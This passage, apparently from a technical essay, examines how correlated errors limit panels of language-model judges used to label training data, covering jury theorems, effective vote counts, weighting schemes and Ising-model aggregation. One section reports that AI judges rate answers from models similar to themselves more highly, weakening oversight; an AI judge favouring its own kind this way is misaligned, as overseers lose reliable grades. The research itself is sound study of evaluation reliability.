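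Liu's own experiments are closer to what a judge does. Three small open models answered yes-or-no questions about whether two questions were duplicates and whether a sentence answered a question. Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate with a single vote on both tasks, but using five votes improved its accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. In one setting, two of its votes on the same item disagreed only 0.6% of the time. Raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B, which makes its output more random, lowered its single-vote accuracy but changed the effect of using five votes from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 2.57. In another comparison, Phi-4-mini was 0.86 points behind Llama with one vote and 1.04 points ahead with five. Anyone choosing a judge for a voting scheme should therefore compare candidates at the number of votes they plan to use.

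A different model can sometimes correct errors that more votes from the same model would only repeat. Komiyama and colleagues combined GPT-OSS-20B with the much weaker Nemotron model, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 in the limit of many votes from 90.0% to 93.3%. The weaker model did not make the same errors on some of the problems the stronger model tended to get wrong.

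## What if several judges make the same mistakes?

A panel of judges improves on its individual members only to the extent that they make mistakes on different items, as GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron did. The error correlation ρ gives a rough estimate of how much improvement to expect.

Suppose that n judges each vote once on a randomly chosen item, that every judge has average accuracy a, and that the mistakes of any two judges have correlation ρ. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score then has variance a(1 − a), and two judges' scores have covariance ρ × a(1 − a). The variance of the sum of all n scores contains n of these variances and n(n − 1) of these covariances. Dividing by n² gives

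variance of the share of correct votes = a(1 − a)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

When ρ = 0, the variance of the share of correct votes is a(1 − a)/n, which shrinks to zero as the panel grows, so the share settles at a. When ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρ × a(1 − a), so however large the panel is, the share varies from item to item and may be below one half on some items.

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance. Setting a(1 − a)/m equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

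effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians use the same correction, named after Leslie Kish, when the people they interview resemble one another. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.1, nine judges are equivalent to 5 independent votes and a hundred to about 9, and the limit is 10. At ρ = 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 votes, and the limit is 2.5. Judges with a competence of 0.55 needed about 540 independent votes to reduce the error to 1%. A panel of such judges can match that only if ρ is below 0.002.

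### Common blind spots

The effective number describes the variance of the vote, not how often the majority is right. Suppose, as a simple model, that all judges are wrong on the same fraction β of the items, a shared blind spot, and that on every other item each judge is independently right with probability p, above one half. As votes are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be right outside the blind spot but stays wrong inside it, so its accuracy approaches 1 − β and never exceeds it.

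With β = 0.05 and p = 0.8, one judge is right on 76% of items, the majority of three on 85%, and the majority of eleven on 94%. Adding more judges can gain at most one more percentage point. The error correlation in this example is 1/6, so eleven judges are equivalent to about four independent ones. Yet their majority is right more often than the majority of five independent judges with the same average accuracy, which would be right 91% of the time. The effective number understates the benefit of extra judges here because the correlation comes entirely from a small group of items that more judges can't fix.

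The blind spot can also make a unanimous verdict less reliable than a single judge's. The eleven judges always agree on items in the blind spot, but seldom on the others, where each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. They are unanimous on about 13% of items, and only 62% of those verdicts are right, compared with 76% for a single judge. If a developer kept only the unanimous labels, thinking them the safest, about 38% of her training labels would be wrong, because of the blind spot. Real sets of items usually include many easy ones that every judge gets right, so the effect is rarely this strong.

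### Shared errors and varying difficulty

One could describe the same example without mentioning shared errors, by saying that judges have a competence of 0 on 5% of items and 0.8 on the rest. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that the two kinds of description are interchangeable in many other cases too.

Judges are *interchangeable* if swapping any of them leaves the probability of every pattern of right and wrong votes unchanged. With an unlimited supply of such judges, the votes behave exactly as if all judges shared a competence q that could vary from item to item, and each voted independently with probability q of being right. Krishna Ladha built a jury theorem on this result in 1993.

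The link to ρ follows in two steps. Two judges are both right on an item with probability q², so over all items they are both right with a probability equal to the average of q². Subtracting a² gives the covariance of their scores, which is therefore the variance of q. Dividing by a(1 − a) gives

ρ = (variance of q across items) / (a(1 − a)).

For interchangeable judges, then, saying that they make the same mistakes is the same as saying that some items are harder for them than others. But q, the share of all such judges who would get an item right, need not match what people call difficulty. It could be low on a question that any schoolchild can answer if the judges all learned the same misconception.

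Even together, average accuracy and ρ don't determine how accurate a large vote will be. If a = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, q has a variance of 0.06. Judge X from the previous section fits these figures, with a competence of 0.8 on 60% of items and 0.3 on the other 40%. Its limiting accuracy (the accuracy of an unlimited vote) is 0.60, no better than a single judgment. A panel with a competence of about 0.72 on 80% of items and about 0.11 on the other 20% has the same a and ρ, but its limiting accuracy is 0.80, which is half the error rate of a single judgment.

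Suppose that all judges are right on 24% of items, all are wrong on 4%, and competence on the remaining 72% is almost exactly one half. The limit is 0.96 if that competence is slightly above one half and 0.24 if it is slightly below, and these are the highest and lowest limits that a = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25 permit. A developer who wants to predict the effect of more judges therefore needs to know how many judges were right on each item in a sample with known answers, because a single correlation doesn't include that information.

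### When do correlated crowds still converge?

Theorists have studied several ways that voters' judgments can depend on one another. In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced a model with an opinion leader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of the other voters in the model copies the leader with some probability.

A small amount of copying can make a large vote among weak judges no more accurate than a single judge. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, is right with probability 0.55 when judging alone, and that each follower copies the leader one time in ten. When the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes in a large group approaches 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so the majority is wrong too. When the leader is right, the share approaches 0.595. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the leader's, which is 55%. The error correlation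 is only 0.01, which gives an effective number of up to 100 votes, and 100 independent votes would be right about 84% of the time. The effective number can therefore greatly overstate a vote's accuracy, as well as understate it. If the followers were right 80% of the time on their own, they would have to copy the leader on more than 37.5% of items before the majority repeated the leader's errors.

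Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's limit still holds with some correlation, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this to many voting rules. For a yes-or-no question, the result requires each voter to be right more often than wrong by some fixed margin, and the average covariance between voters' errors to approach zero as the group grows. By the variance formula, the variance of the share of correct votes then also approaches zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most that variance divided by (a − 1/2)², where a is the voters' average accuracy.

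That expression depends heavily on the margin. At a = 0.55, the inequality guarantees an error below 1% in an unlimited panel only if ρ is below about 0.0001. The bound is conservative, but the opinion leader example shows that a correlation of 0.01 can be enough to make the panel fail at that accuracy.

Pivato's main application is to social networks. If voters' errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, the average covariance approaches zero as the population grows, provided the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. In a population of a million, where each person's errors correlate with those of 200 acquaintances, the average correlation is at most 0.0002. The result still holds if a few people have enormous numbers of contacts. It fails if every pair of voters has the same fixed chance of being connected, because the number of contacts then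 grows in proportion to the population.

Language-model judges look more like the case that fails. A new model trained on much the same text as its predecessors, by similar methods, is likely to share errors with all of them, so adding it to the panel barely changes the average correlation. Dietrich and List reached the related conclusion in 2004 that if all voters rely on the same few fallible sources, even a huge electorate can be no more reliable than those sources.

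### How many votes are nine model judges worth?

Whether combining model judges is useful therefore depends on how correlated their errors are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge classified one sentence as following from the other, contradicting it, or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label served as the correct answer. The judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

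The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A panel of five was equivalent to 1.96 on average, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. The majority of all nine was right on 72.0% of the items. In a simulation where each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently of the others, the majority was right on about 94%.

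Part of this gap might arise because some items are harder than others. The study sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed, and estimated the judges' error rates separately in each group. This accounted for 6.8% of the gap, and using ten groups accounted for 13.5%. By de Finetti's theorem, all of the shared error among interchangeable judges could be described as variation in q, so the small percentages show that disagreement among people is a poor guide to which items the models will misjudge.

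All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent votes would have produced less than one such item. Some of the 51 may not be real errors, since on 22 of them no label had the support of most annotators. The judges also tended to see contradictions, which explains about half of these failures, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only about one item in six. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their votes had been independent. Unanimity was still a good sign, because accuracy on the other items was only 63.1%.

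Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature hardly changed the effective number. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The test most similar to making training data used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes on this test. Their majority picked the better answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for nine independent votes.

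Larger panels help little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes on three sentence tasks of the same kind. They also measured how closely the spread of the panel's votes matched the spread of human opinion, which matters if a developer wants to preserve disagreement instead of picking a winner. By that measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels, and by extrapolation an unlimited panel would be worth at most 4.

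Two studies of tasks with more objective answers found similar limits. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. Each judge saw the reference answer and said whether the solution was correct, over 64,824 verdicts. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. Even that slight gain may be partly due to picking the best jury after seeing the results. If the three members of that jury had made errors independently, it would have been right about 97% of the time.

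*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 87% may overstate the agreement, though. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then any question that only one model got wrong counts as 100%.

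| Panel | Average member | Best member | Majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: nine judges, sentence pairs | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Laddha and colleagues: best three-judge jury | 89.3% | 89.55% | 89.61% | about 97% |
| Manrique and colleagues: 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% | about 98% |

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing blindly among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7%. The figure therefore doesn't justify their conclusion that the group as a whole "knows" the answer but cannot find it by voting. It is more useful to compare the results with the blind-spot model. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, while all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, and some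 of those failures were not the models' fault, such as one on a question about a document they hadn't been given. Most of the majority's errors therefore came from questions on which some models were right but were outvoted, and counting only the questions that every model got wrong would badly underestimate them.

Errors in an answer key also inflate all these correlations, because judges who give the right answer are all marked wrong on the same questions. This probably explains at most part of the pattern, which appears with human labels, automatically checked solutions and expert-written questions, but it makes the exact figures less certain.

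### What correlation does to a voting threshold

A developer who is more concerned about keeping bad training data than losing good data may require more than a simple majority to approve an item. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) examines how shared errors affect the choice of voting threshold. In the study, 28 models approved or rejected 1,557 items of four kinds: claims to check against evidence, mathematical solutions, computer programs, and answers that might be popular misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each item, for a total of 174,384 votes.

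Their theory treats each vote as the result of a hidden score, which is the sum of a part common to all judges and a part private to each. A judge approves when the score falls on one side of a cut-off. The *latent correlation* is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part. It is larger than ρ for the same judges. For example, when judges are right about half the time, a latent correlation of 0.59 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.40.

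If a single judge is right with probability p, above one half, the error rate of an unlimited majority in this model is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √(latent correlation)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Open models from different families had average latent correlations of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For a judge with 80% accuracy, that leaves an error rate of about 14% after unlimited voting, down from 20%. The formula is fairly kind to voting, because its smooth distribution of competence always satisfies Dietrich and Spiekermann's tendency to competence, so a larger panel never does harm. When one model voted repeatedly, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes made almost no difference.

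Correlated errors weaken a strict threshold the most. Suppose each of five judges approves a quarter of bad answers, and the developer keeps only the answers that all five approve. If the judges' errors were independent, about one bad answer in a thousand would get through. With a latent correlation of 0.6, about one in twenty would get through under Li and Hai's model, roughly fifty times as many. Multiplying the judges' error rates would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the training data's purity.

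When Li and Hai tested the theory on items they had not used to estimate the correlations, it predicted the losses of different committees and thresholds much better than a model that assumed independent errors (an R² of 0.967 against 0.840). The benefit for choosing a threshold was smaller. On a scale where simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, choosing the threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases but reduced the loss only a little more, to 50.77. Knowing about shared errors therefore helps a developer predict how bad her data will be more than it helps her improve the data.

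### Do stronger models err more alike?

These correlations are more worrying because the best large-scale evidence suggests they are not just a passing weakness of particular models, at least for models up to early 2025.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared company and architecture.

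High accuracy can produce such a pattern even if models don't come to think more alike. Strong models get the straightforward questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) partly answer this objection in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity still rose with capability. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not the main cause. Their analysis is preliminary, covers only two benchmarks and cannot rule out errors in the answer key, but it makes difficulty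 alone an unlikely explanation.

Choosing judges from different companies protects less against shared mistakes than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, two judges from the same developer had an error correlation only about 0.05 higher than two from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 independent votes, compared with 2.09 for an average panel of seven, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard items.

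A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading, and a panel does not fix this if all its members share those errors too. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers as the key for grading other models. The judge then marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges graded free-form answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

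If such verdicts become training labels, the errors that get through are the ones the judges share with the model, not a random sample. These shared errors are the ones that most need correction from another source.

### When a panel still helps

Panels can still help. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards answers from its members' own families.

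*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reconciles this with its own results by distinguishing the average judge from the best one. A panel usually beats its average member because the errors its members don't share cancel out. In the table above, the majority was 4.5 percentage points better than the average judge on the sentence pairs, and almost 10 points better than the average model on Colombian law. It did much less well against the best member, scoring 6 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Colombian law because the weaker models often outvoted it.

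A developer can identify the best judge only if she has items with known answers from the same kind of task. Without them, she may pick a poor judge, and using a panel is a reasonable way to reduce that risk. The panel improves label accuracy by a few percentage points, but it does not raise 70% accuracy to near certainty.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. On the three sets of sentence tasks in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This suggests that the items themselves don't make a low effective number unavoidable. The comparison favours people, however. The simulation drew labels at random from the hundred that annotators had given to each item, and the most common of those hundred labels counted as correct. If most people misread a sentence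 in the same way, their misreading became the right answer, and any model that read the sentence correctly was counted as wrong. Human panels may well share fewer errors than model panels, but this comparison cannot detect the errors that most people share.

Changing which judges are on the panel can also help a little. Li and colleagues compared panels of the five or seven most accurate judges with all other panels of the same size. On each of their four datasets, some other panel was both more accurate and more diverse. Replacing one or two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong judges often made the same errors, so a weaker judge with different errors improved the vote more than another strong one did.

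## Can giving better judges more weight repair the vote?

Weaker judges can outvote a better one, as happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Colombian law questions. A developer could try to prevent this by giving better judges more weight. How well that works depends on whether the judges' errors are independent and on how the developer identifies the better judges.

### Unequal judges with independent errors

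Suppose three judges make independent errors and are right with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right (0.324), if the best judge and exactly one other are right (0.432), or if only the two weaker judges are right (0.036). The total is 0.792, below the best judge's 0.9. Adding more judges at 0.6 would eventually help, but it would take over thirty of them for the majority to match the best judge.

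Average competence does not determine the majority's accuracy either. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, compare two groups of three voters whose average competence is 0.6. If all three voters have competence 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648. If their competences are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, that probability rises to 0.666.

Condorcet's limit survives unequal competence fairly well. The majority's accuracy still approaches 1 if every judge's competence exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Boland, and separately Owen, Grofman and Feld, showed in 1989 that it is enough for the average competence to do so, which leaves room for many judges who are worse than chance. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. In all practical cases, the accuracy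 of n judges approaches 1 exactly when

√n × (average competence − 1/2)

grows without limit. The expected number of right votes exceeds half the panel by n times the average margin, while chance moves the count by an amount proportional to √n. The expected lead has to outgrow the noise.

Giving better judges more weight does not repair the vote if the accuracy of new judges falls toward one half too fast. Suppose the k-th judge is right with probability 1/2 + 1/(4k), so that the first is right 75% of the time, the second 62.5% and the third 58.3%. An unweighted majority of these three is right 72.4% of the time, and its accuracy falls toward 50% as more judges are added. If the k-th judge is instead right with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√k), the accuracy of an unweighted majority approaches about 84%.

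Condorcet's other conclusion, that each enlargement of the group helps, holds in fewer cases. It fails for the judges at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whose majority vote is less accurate than the best judge alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to it. The conclusion does hold if the developer picks judges at random from a pool whose average accuracy is above one half, because each new judge then has the same expected accuracy as the existing ones. But to pick at random, the developer has to ignore whatever she knows about which judges are better.

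### The best weights

Bayes' rule shows how to use that knowledge. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely before anyone votes, and a judge with competence p votes for A. That vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is correct as if B is. When errors are independent, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds that A is correct = (sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over judges who chose A) − (the same sum over judges who chose B).

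The most accurate rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each judge has weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being correct. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman published it in 1984. A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and a judge who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so that judge's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

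In the example, the best judge has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each. Since 2.20 exceeds their combined weight of 0.82, the weighted vote always follows the best judge and is right 90% of the time. Six judges with 0.6 accuracy would all have to disagree with the best judge to overrule it. A panel of the best judge and six such judges is right 90.1% of the time, so even with perfect weights, the weaker judges barely improve accuracy.

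*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* examines when equal votes are the best rule. For three judges who all beat chance, equal votes are best if the two weaker judges' weights add up to at least the strongest judge's weight. If two judges are each right 60% of the time, weighting helps a developer only when the third is right more than about 69% of the time.

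*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the weights to questions with K possible answers. A judge who is right with probability p, and whose errors fall equally on all the wrong options, gets a weight of log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). The paper also proves that the weighted vote is more accurate than every judge on the panel unless one judge's weight is at least the sum of all the others'.

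Weights can also correct for the lopsided judges who checked feedback on student programs. If independent judges each accept 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, an acceptance adds log(0.96/0.75), or 0.25, to the log odds that the feedback is valid, while a rejection subtracts log(0.25/0.04), or 1.83. One rejection therefore outweighs seven acceptances, so a large weighted panel accepts feedback only if more than about 88% of its judges do, compared with 50% under majority rule.

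All of this assumes that a judge's competence is the same on every item. If an item misleads the best judges, giving them more weight makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Estimating skill without known answers

The simplest way to find p is to test judges on items with known answers, but developers often want panels because they have few such items. Bradley and Thompson suggest letting voters weight themselves. Each voter gets as many votes as there are questions and can cast several on the questions they know best. This works if voters can tell where they are competent. Language models' confidence was a poor guide to their competence in Althoubi's tests, so a developer has little reason to rely on it.

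In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that uses only the votes:

1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each judge errs on items of each true label.
3. Put these error rates into Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for every label, which gives more weight to judges with fewer apparent errors.
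4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

From the second round on, the guesses are probabilities, so an item with an 80% chance of being valid counts as 0.8 of a valid item and 0.2 of an invalid one. The method assumes that judges err independently given an item's true label.

Votes alone can reveal skill because good judges agree with others more often than poor ones do. Suppose both labels are equally common and each judge is equally accurate on both. Let p be a judge's probability of being correct, and let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect judge. For two judges with independent errors, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is s₁ × s₂. Judges with p of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have s values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The best judge agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, a difference of 0.16, and the weaker two agree with each other on 52%,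 a difference of 0.04. A developer who sees only these differences can calculate s₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8 and the best judge's p is 0.9.

However, s₁ = −0.8 also solves the equation. The same votes are equally likely if the judges' competences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and every true label is the opposite of what the developer thought. A judge who is right 90% of the time says yes on 90% of the items whose answer is yes, and a judge who is right 10% of the time says yes on 90% of the items whose answer is no. Swapping every true label and replacing every competence p with 1 − p therefore never changes how likely the votes are, so collecting more votes cannot settle which version is true.

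Researchers usually choose between the versions by assuming that most judges are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's model to find verdicts that are likely to be wrong, and chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote. The paper also warns that the model can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

That assumption is usually safe for a dataset as a whole. But if judges' competence can vary between kinds of item, one can make the same swap within only one kind, such as the hardest proofs, and the votes are still equally likely. Without further assumptions, votes therefore cannot distinguish a kind of item that judges usually get right from one that misleads them, so the developer has to assume that judges beat chance on each kind separately.

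Shared errors make the estimates worse. In a second example, the three competences are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, but the weaker judges make mostly the same mistakes and agree with each other on 90% of items. The best judge still agrees with each of them on 58%. The shared errors raise the weaker judges' estimated competence to 0.95 in the calculation above and lower the best judge's to 0.59. A vote with the resulting weights follows the weaker pair whenever they agree and is right 64% of the time, although the best judge alone would be right 90% of the time.

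This may explain some disappointing results with real judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy on the main set of sentence pairs from 72.0% to 70.7%. None of the paper's stable weighting methods closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset, even with weights based on known answers.

Ai and colleagues had more success by estimating four models' accuracies from how often the models gave the same answers, then using the estimates to weight the models' votes. Compared with equal votes, this raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on UltraFeedback, a set of answer pairs, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best single model scored lower than the weighted vote on UltraFeedback (73.1%) but higher on MMLU (91.0%). Some panels with weaker members gained more, up to 14 percentage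 points. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions, also reports that simple weights based on past patterns of agreement can be enough to exploit differences in the models' errors.

In Ai and colleagues' tests, weighting the votes helped more on questions where several models made the same mistake. They collected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Equal votes were right on 17.2% of these questions and weighted votes on 24.8%, a gain of over seven percentage points, compared with about one on the full test. About three quarters of the labels from the weighted vote were still wrong.

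### Modelling the shared errors

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tries to estimate the dependence between judges as well as their skill. Its Ising model gives each judge a tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges a *coupling* that makes joint yes votes more or less likely. If the couplings are the same whatever the true label, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for overlap between judges. If the couplings depend on the label, the best rule also considers which judges agree with each other, because that is evidence about the label.

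A rule that assumes judges are independent can provably keep making errors at a constant rate, however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. Suppose half of a model's answers are safe and half are harmful. On safe answers, judges vote independently, and each has a 40% chance of calling the answer harmful. On harmful answers, they all react to the same cue. In 70% of these cases, 90% of judges call the answer harmful, and in the other 30%, only 10% do. Each judge is therefore right on 60% of safe answers and 66% of harmful ones.

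A rule that assumes the judges are independent labels an answer harmful when enough of them call it harmful. With a large panel, this rule misses three in ten harmful answers, so 15% of all labels are wrong. The best rule makes almost no errors, because only safe answers split the judges 40 to 60. It labels an answer harmful even when only 10% of judges call it harmful, since a large panel almost never comes that close to unanimity on a safe answer.

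This works only because the judges' shared errors look different from their correct verdicts. If judges reacted to safe answers in the same all-or-nothing way, with 90% of them right on 70% of the answers and only 10% right on the rest, no rule for combining their verdicts could get the error rate below 30%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their method with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was correct. The researchers estimated all weights and couplings without known answers.

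| Task | Equal votes | Weights assuming independence | Same couplings for both labels | Couplings that depend on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Comments | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better of the two Ising models gained 7 to 10 percentage points over weights that assume independence. This is the strongest evidence that better aggregation can recover some of the loss caused by correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reported poor results, but it tested simpler methods, so the two findings do not directly conflict. However, the main comparison for the Ising models omits the best single judge, which beat every stable aggregation method on three of the four datasets in that earlier study. The method also needs a lot of data. With ten judges, the model with label-dependent couplings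 requires estimating over 100 quantities, and the results in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The theorem describes the ideal rule, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have not yet proved that their approximate fitting procedure finds it.

The right correction also depends on which judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) ranked answer pairs by how well the votes supported the majority's choice and kept only the best supported, as a developer might when selecting training data. One of its filters divides the number of judges in the majority by the square root of the sum of all their error correlations, counting each judge's correlation with itself as 1. Four judges with independent errors score 2, while four whose errors correlate at 0.5 score about 1.3. This filter suits errors that most of the panel shares. When only a small group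 of judges has a common weakness, such as a preference for the first answer, counting the majority's supporters outside that group works better.

No fixed rule they tested was best in both situations, so they used 100 human-labeled examples to choose a rule for each new dataset. This led them to choose plain majority voting for all eight fact-checking datasets they tried.

Their results also show that more independent information does not always produce better labels when every judge has an equal vote. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, but their majority picked the better answer in 93.3% of 400 pairs. A panel of 11, which added three Gemini models and five much weaker open models, was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes but was right on 91.5%.

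### Judges of the judges

Another way to get weights is to have someone evaluate the judges. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, study this arrangement, which resembles academic conferences where senior researchers decide how much each reviewer's opinion should count. Call the senior evaluator a chair. In their simulations, a chair with competence c estimates a judge's competence as the probability that the two of them agree:

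cp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = 1/2 + 2(c − 1/2)(p − 1/2).

A chair who is even slightly better than chance therefore ranks the judges correctly and knows which are better than chance, but underestimates the differences between them. The resulting weights can still work almost as well as the best ones. In one example, five judges have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Equal weights give the right answer 82% of the time, and the best weights 90%. A chair with a competence of 0.6 achieves 89.8%, although reproducing the best weights exactly would require a competence above 0.962. A chair with a competence below one half would do great harm by giving the good judges negative weights.

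Making someone a chair also means losing a vote. Abramowitz and colleagues simulated groups of 5 and 11 people with unknown competences and picked the chairs at random. When competences were spread evenly over a range, appointing one chair usually did worse than letting everyone vote equally. One chair helped when competences clustered around a moderate average or when high skill was rare. Appointing two chairs seldom did better than appointing one.

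These results assume that everyone errs independently, including the chair. If the chair shares errors with the weaker judges, she agrees with them more often and therefore overrates them, as Dawid and Skene's method does. So a language model chosen to weight other models should make different mistakes from theirs.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Votes alone cannot show that a majority is misled, but people may know something about each other's mistakes. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking everyone to answer the question and to predict how the others would answer. Their rule chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

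A puzzle that Qiu, Carroll and Allen use to present their paper *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) shows the idea. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it is back where it started? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct one is 4, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. (The question appeared on the American SAT in 1982, and its setter got it wrong.)

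Suppose 70% of people answer 3 and expect only 5% of others to answer 4. The remaining 30% answer 4, but they realise most people will get the question wrong, so they expect only 20% to agree with them. The average prediction for 4 is 9.5%, and its actual share is 30%, so the rule chooses 4 despite the majority for 3.

Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule finds the correct answer in an infinitely large group of similar people. The proof assumes that these people answer honestly, start from the same beliefs and reason correctly from what they know. In practice, the people who know the answer must also know that others will get it wrong, and the people who are wrong must expect less disagreement than the first group does.

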